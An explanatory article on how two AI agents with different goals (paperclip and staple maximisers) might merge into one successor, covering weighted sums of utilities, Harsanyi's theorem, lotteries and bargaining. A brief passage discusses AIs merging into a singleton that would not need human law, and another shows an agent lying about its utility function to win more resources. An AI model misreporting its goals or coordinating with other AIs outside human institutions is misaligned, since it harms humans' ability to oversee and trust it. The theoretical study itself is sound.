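# How two agents with different goals can merge into one without mutual trust: bargaining, lotteries and verification

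## What it means for two agents to merge

Two artificial agents with different goals merge when they agree on the design of a single successor, build it, and hand over everything they own to it. This successor, called the joint agent, pursues some combination of their goals. The idea took shape in mailing-list and forum posts from 2008 onward and draws on older work in game theory and cryptography. It interests people because it seems to let two agents who have no reason to believe each other avoid both a war and an endless series of contracts.

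The usual example comes from Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Agent A wants to convert the universe into paperclips, and agent B wants to convert it into staples. They can't both have their way, but they can both lose, for instance by fighting a war that devastates them both, so they have a reason to look for a deal.

### Goals, gains and fallbacks

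A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. In the simplest version of the example, A's utility is the number of paperclips in the world, in millions, so a world with 60 million paperclips is worth 60 to A however many staples it contains. Dai's own version uses a step function that gives each agent 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. An even split is then worth nothing to either agent, so the shape of the function strongly affects what kind of deal makes sense.

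An expected utility maximiser chooses between options with uncertain results by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability, adding these up for each option, and picking the option with the highest total. In Dai's example, an agent values the contents of a locked safe at 3 units and can try one combination for a dollar, which would otherwise buy it something worth 2 units. The agent is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, so trying is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. This is more than 2, so the agent pays. It would keep the dollar if it were less than two-thirds sure.

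To see what two agents can gain from each other, suppose that A and B each own a factory site that would suit the other better. A owns the southern site, which can make 30 million paperclips or 60 million staples. B owns the northern site, which can make 60 million paperclips or 30 million staples. Either site can also divide its time between the two products.

| Plan | Paperclips (millions) | Staples (millions) |
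|---|---|---|
| Each agent works its own site for itself | 30 | 30 |
| Both sites divide their time evenly | 45 | 45 |
| North makes paperclips, south makes staples | 60 | 60 |
| North makes paperclips, south divides its time evenly | 75 | 30 |
| South makes staples, north divides its time evenly | 30 | 75 |

Both agents should reject a plan that yields 45 paperclips and 45 staples when 60 of each is available. From 60 of each, any change that yields more paperclips yields fewer staples, and the same holds for the two plans that yield 75 of one item and 30 of the other. These three plans lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of attainable outcomes that cannot get better for one agent without getting worse for the other. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* applies the same test to the policy of an agent that acts for two principals, the parties whose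 interests it serves.

The disagreement point is what each agent expects to get without a merger. Here it is 30 million paperclips for A and 30 million staples for B, since each can carry on alone. A will refuse any deal that gives it fewer than 30 million paperclips, and B will refuse any that gives it fewer than 30 million staples, so the deals worth discussing lie on the frontier between (75, 30) and (30, 75). If the alternative to a deal were a war that destroyed half of all output, the disagreement point might fall to 15 million each, and more deals would be better for both agents than no deal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes a similar fallback, in which two players who consider building one machine to act for both go back to competing separately if the terms don't attract them.

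### Trade or merge

A and B could reach 60 of each by swapping sites, without building anything new. Why would they go to the trouble of merging?

In *trade or merge?* (16 July 2008), Dai observed that two corporations that want to cooperate can either trade or merge, and that the choice depends on which overheads they would rather bear. The overheads of trade are bargaining, enforcing contracts, and losing deals because one side knows something the other doesn't. All three arise in the example of the two factories. The agents must bargain again whenever a new site appears. Each needs some remedy if the other takes a site and gives nothing back. And if only A knows how well the southern site makes staples, B can't tell whether A is describing it honestly, and may turn down a swap that would have doubled B's output.

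Dai had discussed similar questions years before with the economist Robin Hanson, in an exchange about whether Intel and Microsoft should merge. In the part of the exchange preserved in Dai (1999), *Merge Intel & Microsoft*, Hanson points out that an agreement between the two firms would be hard to monitor. Intel could give the computer maker Dell a discount without telling Microsoft, or claim to give discounts that it didn't give. Hanson compares this to the pressures that break up cartels.

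A corporate merger removes some of these problems, because there is no longer a second firm to cheat. But it brings what economists call agency costs, which are the losses that arise when the people running an organisation serve their own ends instead of the owners', plus what the owners spend on monitoring them. The merged company bears these costs for as long as it exists, because it is made up of people with their own careers and opinions, and a bigger company has more of them to monitor.

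For artificial agents, Dai argued, this last cost could largely disappear. A and B would create a third agent whose goal is a weighted average of their two utility functions, and give it all their information and physical assets. The new agent would have no career to pursue. Its builders would still have to check that it will optimise the agreed goal, but only once, while building it. Dai thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing agent is running. He had evidently been thinking about that problem, since the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a message called "prove your source code" two days earlier. He didn't explain why checking a new agent should be easier, but presumably it is because an existing agent can display one program and run another, whereas two builders working on the same machine can both see what goes into it.

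Dai gave no figures for any of these costs, and his case depends on the claim that one check is enough. That claim holds only if both builders can understand the agent they are building and it keeps its goal after they give up control of it. A mistake would also be serious because, unlike two firms that discover a bad clause in their contract, two agents that have given everything away have nothing left to renegotiate with. The builders may not understand the design. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein cites the uninterpretability of AI systems and the difficulty of measuring their capabilities as reasons to expect information failures between AI and humanity. Agents built like those systems might have the same trouble with each other.

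If the argument is correct, it also applies to more than two agents. A joint agent that meets a third agent must again choose between trade and merger, and the same reasoning favours merger. Dai therefore tentatively suggested that any society of AIs would voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals, which would maximise a weighted average of all their original utility functions.

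He was less sure about minds that cannot merge in this way but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree that each will rewrite its own goals to match a common one. He thought this should work as well as a merger if somebody, such as a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the rewriting. While there are many groups, two of them can ask a third to do this, but the last two have nobody to ask, so the process may stall one step short of a singleton. The difficulty arises because each group alters itself in private, and the other has to trust either that group or a referee. If A and B build one agent in front of each other, they don't obviously need a referee, which is much of the attraction of merging that way.

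Dai also saw that the argument seems to treat intelligence as only optimisation, a view he had himself opposed. He answered that a mind may have aims that don't fit this view, such as answering philosophical questions, but that once it has satisfied them, its work on its remaining goals can count as optimisation. In September he found a more serious problem, which he illustrated with the paperclip and staple agents. Two expected utility maximisers may refuse to merge into a third even when both stand to gain from some kind of merger.

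The singleton idea has often been repeated without its original qualifications. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 post, used it to challenge an argument by Hanson. He had argued that people should care less about whether future machines share human values and more about whether they are law-abiding, since machines that used one body of law among themselves and with humans would leave human property alone. The post countered that AIs able to combine their utility functions would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, which would remove the basis for Hanson's hope. That follows only if merging takes fewer resources than law for the agents concerned, which nobody has shown.

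### Bargaining and enforcement

A and B may fail to agree on which outcome to aim for, which is a bargaining problem, or they may agree and then cheat, which is an enforcement problem. Most of the literature on mergers addresses one of these problems and leaves the other to be solved elsewhere.

Scholars of international relations arrived at the same division independently. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to his colleagues' habit of treating an issue such as arms control or trade as a problem of either coordination or cheating. He argued that nearly every issue involves both, because states must first agree on one of many possible treaties and then enforce it. Self-enforcing agreements, such as some air traffic rules, are rare.

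Following John Nash and Thomas Schelling, two founders of bargaining theory, Fearon describes a bargaining problem as a situation in which the parties prefer any of several workable agreements to no agreement, but rank those agreements differently. In the factory example, A likes (75, 30) best among the deals in the table and B likes (30, 75) best, but each would prefer 60 of each to acting alone. Fearon adds two features that the table omits. Real bargaining takes time, with offers, counteroffers and long periods of holding out. Also, neither side usually knows the least that the other would accept, so both have ample opportunity to bluff.

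Vladimir Slepnev, who has written about mergers under the name cousin it, points out that the two agents have no reason to disagree about getting to the frontier. If a proposed merger falls short of it, some other merger would suit both agents better, and they will switch to that. They can disagree only about which point on the frontier to choose.

Enforcement is a different problem. Suppose that A and B have agreed on 60 million of each product and now have to swap sites. If both hand over their sites, each gets 60. If A hands over its site and B keeps its own, B runs both and makes 90 million staples, and A gets nothing. If neither hands over, they are back at 30 each. B does better by keeping its site whatever A does (90 instead of 60, or 30 instead of nothing), and A is in the same position. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a deal that both sides want and both are tempted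 to break. Fearon uses a repeated version of it for the enforcement phase of his model, where the fear of retaliation in later rounds can keep states honest. But an agent that gives up its only factory cannot retaliate later. A merger is meant to remove the temptation instead, by putting both sites under an agent that has no interest in favouring either side.

Fearon found that good enforcement can make bargaining harder. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating becomes less attractive because there is more future cooperation to lose. But a long future also makes favourable terms more valuable, so each side has more reason to hold out for them. A merger is an extreme case because its terms last forever and there may be no second chance to improve them. By Fearon's logic, we should expect A and B to haggle very hard over those terms.

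*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post from 2026, supposes that two AIs can make fully credible commitments and have no private information. Even under these assumptions, which strongly favour enforcement, they can lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% of a resource for one and 70% for the other. Each then falls back on its outside option, which may be conflict. An agent can use its ability to bind itself to refuse a deal as well as to keep one. The post includes the written specification of a jointly trained successor among the things that AIs might bargain over. A merger therefore doesn't avoid the problem, since the AIs can still make incompatible demands about what the joint agent should want.

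### What "without mutual trust" means

In a merger without mutual trust, neither agent relies on the other's goodwill or promises. Agent A does not assume that agent B is honest, wishes A well, or will keep its word when doing so would set back B's goals. A may still assume that B will act in its own interest. Predicting that a staple maximiser will do whatever yields the most staples does not require trust in this sense, and several schemes for merging depend on such predictions.

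Instead of trusting each other, the agents may rely on physical monitoring, mathematics or hardware. A can watch the joint agent being built and see which parts go into it. A valid proof is valid whoever supplies it, and a sealed message may be secure because opening it early would take more computation than anyone can do. A chip may be designed to run only the program it reports. Each of these can fail, and an agent that relies on a chip may have replaced its trust in B with trust in the chip's maker.

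The agents also don't always have these things equally. If B can think much faster than A, B may be able to read a message that A considers sealed, and a design that both inspect may contain something only B understands.

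## Giving the joint agent a weighted sum of both goals

Before A and B can build a joint agent, they have to decide what it should want. If they follow Dai's proposal of a weighted average, they must choose two numbers, the weights w_A and w_B, and the joint agent maximises

w_A × (A's expected utility) + w_B × (B's expected utility).

A joint agent that reaches the Pareto frontier behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of both goals, even if nothing in its code mentions weights. This is because, for every point on the frontier, some pair of weights gives that point the highest possible weighted sum. The same holds if A and B choose a different rule, such as making paperclips on odd days and staples on even days, or always helping whichever of them has less, as long as the resulting agent reaches the frontier.

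### Finding the weights with a straight line

The proof is geometric. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives it for an agent that acts for two principals. *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 forum post restating a result by Stuart Armstrong, relies on the same idea.

Each plan is a point on a graph with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. In the example of the two factories, making only paperclips is the point (90, 0), making only staples is (0, 90), and using each site for what it does best is (60, 60).

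The agents can also use lotteries. If they flip a fair coin between (90, 0) and (60, 60), A expects 75 million paperclips and B expects 30 million staples, halfway between the two points. A biased coin gives another point on the same line. So if two points are attainable, every point on the line between them is too. Mathematicians call such a set convex, meaning roughly that it has no dents. The factories could reach these points without a coin by dividing a site's time, but lotteries guarantee convexity even when there is nothing to divide. Critch and Russell assume that the agent draws lots once, at the start, and follows the selected plan from then on.

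Next, pick any point on the frontier, such as (60, 60). It is on the frontier, so the region above and to the right of it contains no attainable points. This empty region is convex, and so is the attainable set. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. Here that line, called a supporting line, passes through (60, 60), and every attainable point lies on or below it. The proof needs lotteries because a point at the bottom of a dent in the frontier might not have a supporting line.

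The slope of the line gives the weights. Along a line on which w_A × (A's utility) + w_B × (B's utility) stays constant, B loses w_A/w_B units for each unit A gains, so the slope is −w_A/w_B. The line can't cut into the empty region, so it can't slope upwards, and we can choose non-negative weights. Since every attainable point is on the line or below it, none has a higher weighted sum than the point we picked.

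With equal weights, (60, 60) has a total of 120, against 105 for (75, 30) and 90 for (90, 0). Because (60, 60) is a corner, any ratio of weights between 1:2 and 2:1 supports the same plan. Above 2:1, the joint agent makes 90 million paperclips and no staples. At exactly 2:1, (60, 60), (75, 30) and (90, 0) all have a total of 180, so the joint agent doesn't care which of them it gets. This is awkward for A, because (75, 30) is the best deal that B would accept, and even the weights that support it don't make the joint agent choose it.

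Conversely, if both weights are above zero, a plan with the highest weighted sum must be on the frontier, since any change that helped one agent without hurting the other would raise the sum. Critch and Russell's version allows a weight of zero in this direction too, which is slightly too broad. If staples have no weight, a plan that destroys metal usable only for staples can still have the highest weighted sum, even though it is not on the frontier.

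### One pair of weights for many decisions

The proof starts from a point on the frontier and derives the weights from it, so A and B still have to choose the point by bargaining. In the discussion under *A fungibility theorem*, one commenter asked why anyone would then bother with the weights. Two agents could bargain their way to a plan, compute the slope at that point, and build a maximiser with the matching weights, but this would only give them the plan they already had. They could instead carry out the plan as soon as they agreed on it. The commenter also pointed out that a procedure can reach the frontier every time and still need different weights for different sets of options, in which case no single weighted sum reproduces its choices.

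A joint agent will face many decisions, and A and B can judge its whole policy in advance, meaning its rules for every situation. Suppose they are about to discover one of two mines, each equally likely. The first mine's ore can become 90 million paperclips or 30 million staples, and the second's can become 30 million paperclips or 90 million staples. If they always divide the ore evenly, they get 45 million paperclips and 15 million staples from the first mine, or 15 million paperclips and 45 million staples from the second, so each agent expects 30 million. Each split is on the frontier for its own mine, but the paperclip-to-staple weights that support it are 1:3 at the first mine and 3:1 at the second. A joint agent with equal weights would make only paperclips at the first mine and only staples at the second, so each agent would expect 45 million.

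So a rule that looks efficient in every case can be wasteful overall, and both agents do better if they fix one pair of weights before they know which situation they will face. A weaker version of the commenter's objection still holds, because the right weights depend on how likely each situation seems beforehand. The proof also constrains only what the joint agent does, so the agent doesn't have to compute a weighted sum of utilities.

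### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi had arrived at weighted sums long before anyone discussed merging AIs. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with how to judge what is good for a society of people. If we translate his theorem into the language of mergers, it has these assumptions:

- A and B are both expected utility maximisers.
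- The joint agent is an expected utility maximiser too.
- All three assign the same probabilities to the results of each option.
- Whenever A and B are both indifferent between two options, so is the joint agent.

The joint agent's utility function must therefore be a weighted sum of the two original agents' utility functions, plus or minus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that A might receive a prize of paperclips and B a prize of staples, and set the joint agent's utility at zero when neither gets anything. In one lottery, a coin decides whether both agents get their prizes or neither does. In another, the coin decides which of them gets its prize, while the other gets nothing. Each agent has a 50% chance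 of its own prize in both lotteries and cares about nothing else, so A and B are indifferent between the two. The joint agent must be indifferent as well, which means that

½ × (value of both prizes) = ½ × (value of A's prize alone) + ½ × (value of B's prize alone).

After the halves cancel, the value of both prizes together is the sum of their separate values. If B gets nothing in every outcome, the joint agent has only A's preferences to follow, so it must value A's prize at A's own utility times some fixed number. That number is A's weight, and B's weight is defined in the same way.

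As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the 1955 version of the theorem allows negative weights, because it only covers cases in which everyone is indifferent. The weights become positive if we also require the joint agent to prefer any option that is better for one agent and no worse for the other. Harsanyi's own proof depends on an assumption he didn't state until 1992, roughly that any outcome for one individual can occur together with any outcome for another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this harmless in ethics, where we can reason about situations that are merely possible. But it is false of the outcomes A and B can actually bring about, since they compete for the same metal. Later authors proved the original theorem without this assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit.

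The assumption of shared beliefs matters more for mergers. The argument about the two lotteries works only if both agents agree on what has a 50% chance. If A thinks the coin will almost certainly land heads and B thinks it will almost certainly land tails, they may no longer be indifferent. Critch and Russell prove that a fixed weighted sum can then leave each agent worse off by its own beliefs.

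Harsanyi also assumes that the group maximises expected utility, which a critic could deny. *A fungibility theorem* points out that the supporting-line proof doesn't need this assumption. The proof needs only that A and B can use lotteries and want to reach the frontier. That makes it the better argument for a merger, because A and B care about not wasting paperclips and staples but have no reason to care whether their successor satisfies the axioms of decision theory.

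### Curved and straight frontiers

How useful the weights are for dividing resources depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose A and B are dividing a stock of metal, and each agent's utility is the square root of the fraction it receives. Each agent then has diminishing returns, since the first quarter of the metal adds 0.5 to its utility and the last quarter adds only 0.13. Half of the metal gives an agent a utility of 0.707, while a coin flip for all of it gives an expected utility of 0.5, so both agents prefer an even split. On the graph, the frontier bulges outwards above the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

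A joint agent that maximises a weighted sum will keep moving metal towards A until a little more would add only as much to the total through A as it takes away through B. If A's share is x, this happens when

w_A / (2√x) = w_B / (2√(1 − x)), which gives x = w_A² / (w_A² + w_B²).

With equal weights, each agent gets half of the metal and a utility of 0.707. With weights of 2 to 1, A gets 80% and a utility of 0.894, while B gets 20% and a utility of 0.447. Each point on this frontier has its own ratio of weights, so A and B can reach any division by adjusting the ratio, and a small change in the ratio makes a small change in the shares.

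Now suppose each agent's utility equals its share. The weighted sum is then w_A × x + w_B × (1 − x), which rises with x if A's weight is higher and falls if B's is. The joint agent therefore gives everything to the agent with the higher weight, even if the difference is slight. If the weights are equal, the sum is the same for every division, so the joint agent is indifferent between them.

| Weights (A to B) | A's share, square-root utility | Utilities of A and B | A's share, linear utility |
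|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.707 and 0.707 | anything from 0% to 100% |
| 1.1 to 1 | 55% | 0.740 and 0.673 | 100% |
| 2 to 1 | 80% | 0.894 and 0.447 | 100% |
| 10 to 1 | 99% | 0.995 and 0.100 | 100% |

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make a similar comparison with human well-being. Two people might have five units each, or one might have ten and the other none. If utility is the square root of well-being, the totals are about 4.47 and 3.16, so the even distribution is better. If utility is linear, both totals are 10. They conclude that Harsanyi's theorem links our attitudes to inequality and risk. Likewise, the joint agent will avoid leaving A with nothing only to the extent that A itself would avoid gambling with its share.

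### Alice, Bob and the cake

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, used the straight case to argue against weighted sums. In his example, Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in how much cake they get, and they want to merge into one expected utility maximiser. The joint agent can give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent to how the cake is divided. Bob won't accept the first option and Alice won't accept the second. An indifferent agent would divide the cake arbitrarily, and the tiniest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose goal the joint agent gets, but an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and whoever loses the toss has a strong reason to back out.

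Ngo thought these difficulties pointed to a deeper one. Once Alice and Bob have merged, the joint agent does not respect their interests separately. They might want it to value fairness between them, but a weighted average of their utilities can't include an additional value. He suggested that they instead agree on a decision procedure in which each does best by taking part honestly, such as having one cut the cake and the other choose a slice.

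One reader replied that the example doesn't take linear utility seriously enough. Most people are alarmed by the risk of getting no cake because they have diminishing returns to cake. An agent with linear utility would trade a guaranteed half of the cake for a 50% chance of slightly more than the whole. If Alice and Bob start with equal power and don't yet know whose cake will be cheaper to make, they should want a joint agent that gives everything to the one whose cake turns out to be cheaper. Similarly, each side in the two mines example accepted a 50% risk of getting nothing because it could then expect 45 million instead of 30 million.

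Slepnev also replied that straight frontiers are unusual. He expected the frontiers of realistic agents to be mostly curved, because their preferences are more complex than a linear desire for one cake. On a curved frontier, the agents can settle on one pair of weights and merge without a coin flip, which they would need only on straight stretches. He gave no evidence about the goals of real AI systems, and an agent that only wants as many paperclips as possible has linear utility. But his expectation is reasonable for agents with a variety of aims, since they will usually satisfy the aims that need the fewest resources first.

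*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a 2013 post about what goals to give a powerful AI, argues against adding a term for equality, because our intuitions about how to distribute good things may not be reliable guides to distributing utility. If Alice and Bob both have diminishing returns, a plain weighted sum will already tend to spread the cake between them, and an extra term would count the same consideration twice. If they have linear returns, insisting on an even split can leave both worse off, as it did in the case of the mines, where each side lost 15 million. Someone who values equality would object to the step in Harsanyi's proof at which the joint agent must be indifferent between "both or neither" and "one or the other". But A and B have no grounds of their own to object, because each faces the same odds either way. Scott Garrabrant and others who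 side with Ngo on this point prefer to give up one of the axioms of expected utility, so that agents can lock in values like fairness by prior agreement.

Ngo accepted the point about linear agents and said he was concerned with bargaining that is even slightly less than ideal. His case is stronger here, because if a tiny difference in cost decides who gets all the cake, Alice has a strong reason to tamper with the costs. He told Slepnev that he had in mind mergers that can only be assembled out of the existing agents. Two spouses who divide their responsibilities will sometimes act inconsistently and fall short of the frontier. They could do better if one of them made every decision and took full account of the other's wishes, but the other would be unwise to hand over that much power. This objection applies to a merger that puts one of the original agents in charge. It applies to a newly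 built joint agent only if A and B can't verify what they have built or can't find out what each of them really wants.

### What a weight measures

The effect of equal weights depends on the units in which each agent measures its utility, so equal weights aren't necessarily fair. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to them all, doesn't change that agent's own choices. Adding doesn't change the joint agent's choices either, but multiplying changes how much that agent's goal counts. Suppose A describes its utility as 2√x instead of √x. Its preferences are the same, but with equal weights its share of the metal rises from 50% to 80%. If A counts single paperclips and B counts staples by the million, equal weights treat one paperclip as worth a million staples.

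Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that we can always choose units that make both weights equal to 1, so that the joint agent maximises a plain sum. They compare adding different people's goods directly to adding lengths and masses. A weight is best understood as an exchange rate, which *A fungibility theorem* calls a price. If A's utility counts millions of paperclips and B's counts millions of staples, weights of 2 to 1 mean that the joint agent will give up to 2 million staples for another million paperclips.

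A and B therefore have to fix their scales before they can discuss weights. The square-root and linear examples above did this by giving each agent 0 for none of the metal and 1 for all of it. This stops A from doubling its numbers but not from lying about the shape of its utility function. Suppose both agents have square-root utility and have agreed on equal weights, but A claims that its utility is linear. The joint agent then maximises x + √(1 − x), which gives A 75% of the metal. A's true utility rises from 0.707 to 0.866, and B's falls from 0.707 to 0.5. Ngo raised the general problem that the usual way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask, and the other agent may lie.

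Even honest agents may find that the weights produce an outcome they didn't expect. In a 2019 forum discussion of merging AIs, one participant worried that if one utility function is much easier to optimise, the joint agent will ignore the other completely. Chance events could determine which goal is easier, so the agents might not be able to correct for this by adjusting the weights in advance. Suppose that some metal can become either one paperclip or three staples. If both utilities are linear and the weights are equal, the joint agent makes only staples. If the utilities are square roots instead, a quarter of the metal still goes to paperclips, because the first few add so much utility.

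If A and B foresaw that either goal might turn out to be easier, A accepted the risk of being crowded out in exchange for a corresponding chance of crowding out B. If they both knew beforehand that staples would be easier, A would have demanded a higher weight or refused to merge. One participant in the same discussion at first doubted that AIs would agree on a weighted sum, but came to think it plausible for two AIs that start with the same beliefs and can reason without limit. Real agents can't consider every contingency, so A could accept a weight that looks generous and end up with no paperclips.

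## When the merger needs a lottery between the goals

A weighted sum can leave one agent with nothing, and in the example Dai published in September 2008, both agents know beforehand which one that will be. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes the item it values, and 0 otherwise. At most one agent can succeed, and the 40% the winner doesn't need is worth nothing to the loser. If each needed only 50%, they could split the universe evenly and merge without difficulty.

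Dai gave no probabilities, so suppose a joint agent has a 0.98 chance of success if it puts everything into paperclips and a 0.99 chance if it puts everything into staples. If A and B fight instead, each has a 0.3 chance of reaching its goal, and both fail with probability 0.4. Because success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent's expected utility is its chance of success.

With equal weights, paperclips score 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 and staples score 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The joint agent therefore makes staples, and it would do the same if the gap were a thousand times smaller. A's chance of success would fall from 0.3 to zero, so A refuses to merge.

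Now suppose a lottery decides the joint agent's goal, with probability p for paperclips and 1 − p for staples. A does better than in a war if 0.98 × p is more than 0.3, which requires p above about 0.31. B does better if 0.99 × (1 − p) is more than 0.3, which requires p below about 0.70. Any p between these bounds is better than war for both agents.

| Arrangement | A's chance of success | B's chance of success |
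|---|---|---|
| War | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Even split of the universe | 0 | 0 |
| Joint agent with equal weights | 0 | 0.99 |
| Lottery with p = 0.35 | 0.343 | 0.644 |
| Lottery with p = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.495 |

Dai wrote that the agent with the weaker prospects should insist on a chance close to 50%. Some later readers asked whether the figure should depend on how the agent would do in a war, and it does. If war were less destructive and gave each agent a 0.45 chance, p would have to lie between about 0.46 and 0.55, which is closer to what Dai had in mind. If A were the weaker fighter, with a 0.2 chance against B's 0.6, the range would be about 0.20 to 0.39, and a fair coin would no longer satisfy B.

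The agents need one big draw rather than many small ones. If they divided the universe into 100 equal regions and tossed a fair coin for each, each agent would have less than a 3% chance of winning the 60 regions it needs.

Adjusting the weights can't replace the lottery either. The joint agent is indifferent between the two goals when w_A × 0.98 = w_B × 0.99. If the weights add up to 1, they are about 0.5025 for paperclips and 0.4975 for staples. An indifferent agent might toss a coin, but it has no reason to, so neither A nor B could count on it. A small change in either chance also breaks the tie. The joint agent makes only paperclips if it learns something that lowers the chance for staples from 0.99 to 0.989, and only staples if the chance for paperclips falls from 0.98 to 0.979 instead. Which goal it pursues would then depend on what it happens to learn next, with odds that neither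 A nor B chose.

### Delegate, draw, build

One reader of Dai's example proposed that both agents delegate their power, flip a coin they both trust, and then build an agent that maximises the winner's utility function. With a fair coin, A has a 0.49 chance of success and B has 0.495, and the joint agent never has to weigh one goal against the other. The scheme assumes that A and B can make a fair draw without a referee and can give up their power before they know the result, both of which are hard problems.

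In Slepnev's more general version, A and B bargain over a probability distribution on pairs of weights rather than over the weights themselves. They then draw one pair from the distribution and give it to the joint agent.

In Dai's example, the agents might draw weights of 9 to 1 or 1 to 9 with equal probability. If they draw 9 to 1, the joint agent pursues paperclips, since these score 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 against 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 for staples. Because B's goal still has some weight, the joint agent would turn to staples if the attempt at paperclips failed in a way that left staples possible. An agent with only A's goal would have no reason to do this. So both agents should slightly prefer this lottery to one between their pure goals.

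A distribution over weights can also deliver deals that no single pair of weights guarantees. In the two-factory example, the best deal for A that B would accept was 75 million paperclips and 30 million staples. The weights that support this deal are 2 to 1, but at those weights the joint agent is equally satisfied with making 90 million paperclips and no staples, or 60 million of each, so it might not choose the deal. A and B can instead toss a fair coin between weights of 3 to 1, which lead to the first of these plans, and 1 to 1, which lead to the second. A then expects 75 million paperclips and B expects 30 million staples. Changing the odds moves the expected result along the straight stretch of the frontier. If 3 to 1 has only a one-in-three chance, A expects 70 million paperclips and B expects 40 million staples.

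When the frontier is curved, the distribution can put all its probability on one pair of weights, and the agents don't need a draw.

In another forum discussion, a participant listed three tools that together are enough to reach every point on the frontier: weighted sums, tie-breaking rules (such as "maximise the sum, and among equal sums choose the one with more paperclips"), and a random choice between agents that use these. Someone replied that the tie-breaking rules are unnecessary, because any point on a flat stretch is a mixture of the corners at its ends. That is true if there are finitely many plans to mix. With infinitely many, a flat stretch can bend smoothly into a curve, so its end isn't a corner and the agents may need a tie-breaking rule to land exactly on it.

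### Rational agents and an "irrational" merger

Dai argued that two agents that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a rational agent but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. He took this as a reason not to expect AIs to obey standard decision theory, which he thought suited individuals better than agents that represent a group.

The rule is the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory. Roughly, adding the same chance of something else to two options shouldn't change which you prefer. Gustafsson (2022) gives several versions in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In the simplest, an agent considers X at least as good as Y if and only if it considers a lottery between X and Z at least as good as the same lottery with Y in place of X. This holds for any third option Z and any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

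A joint agent that obeys this axiom can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. If it considers staples at least as good as paperclips, that ranking must still hold when each option is mixed equally with staples. The first mixture is staples for certain, and the second is a fair coin toss between paperclips and staples, so staples for certain are at least as good as the coin toss. If the agent prefers paperclips, the same steps show that paperclips for certain are at least as good as the coin toss.

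Economists discussed this conflict long before people discussed merging AIs. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) describes a doctor with one kidney to give and two patients with an equal claim to it. Many people think the doctor should draw lots, even though it would be equally good for either patient to get the kidney. But under expected utility theory, if the two outcomes are equally good, a draw can't be better than simply picking a patient. Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to attack Harsanyi's theorem.

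Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, proved that even a weak concern for equal chances violates the independence axiom. In one of their examples, a person would rather have $8 while somebody else gets $5 than have $7 each. A coin toss is then added. On heads, this person gets $1,000 and the other gets nothing, and on tails they get one of the two smaller divisions. The person may now choose $7 each for tails, to make up for the other's bad luck on heads. This seems decent, but the axiom says the $1,000 shouldn't affect the choice, because the chance of getting it is the same whichever division the person chooses.

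The doctor wants a lottery for the sake of fairness, but A cares only about paperclips and B only about staples, and they agree to a coin flip because both prefer it to war. A ranks paperclips for certain first (0.98), then the coin (0.49), war (0.3) and staples for certain (0). B ranks staples for certain first (0.99), then the coin (0.495), war (0.3) and paperclips for certain (0). They couldn't agree on either certain option, because one of them would prefer war. Both agents rank the coin between its two possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

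If A and B toss the coin before they build the merged agent, no agent ever has to prefer the toss to both of its possible results. A and B are ordinary maximisers before the toss, and so is the agent they build after it. Dai's example therefore shows that a group can settle on a lottery that no single maximiser would strictly prefer to both results, but not that the group's successor will be irrational.

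Drawing lots to choose the joint agent's goal doesn't violate Harsanyi's theorem, because the theorem constrains the preferences of a joint agent, and that agent doesn't exist until after the draw. Its goal is then a weighted average of the original utilities, as the theorem requires. Ngo thought that even a coin toss breaks the rules, because the theorem doesn't allow the joint agent a probability distribution over such averages.

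The philosopher John Broome, replying to Diamond, suggested another way to save the axiom, which is to describe the outcomes more fully. Getting a kidney through a fair draw is then a different outcome from getting it because the doctor picked you, and the doctor can value the fair draw without breaking any axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but point out that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes. This approach would also be a poor design for a merger, because a joint agent that valued fair draws would have a goal that neither A nor B shares, and might spend resources on it.

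### A joint agent that likes coin tosses

Garrabrant would rather give up the axiom. He describes agents that, roughly speaking, multiply their members' expected utilities instead of adding them. In Dai's example, with equal influence for both members, such an agent maximises 0.98p × 0.99(1 − p). The product is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at about 0.243 when p is one half. The agent therefore strictly prefers flipping a fair coin to pursuing either goal for certain.

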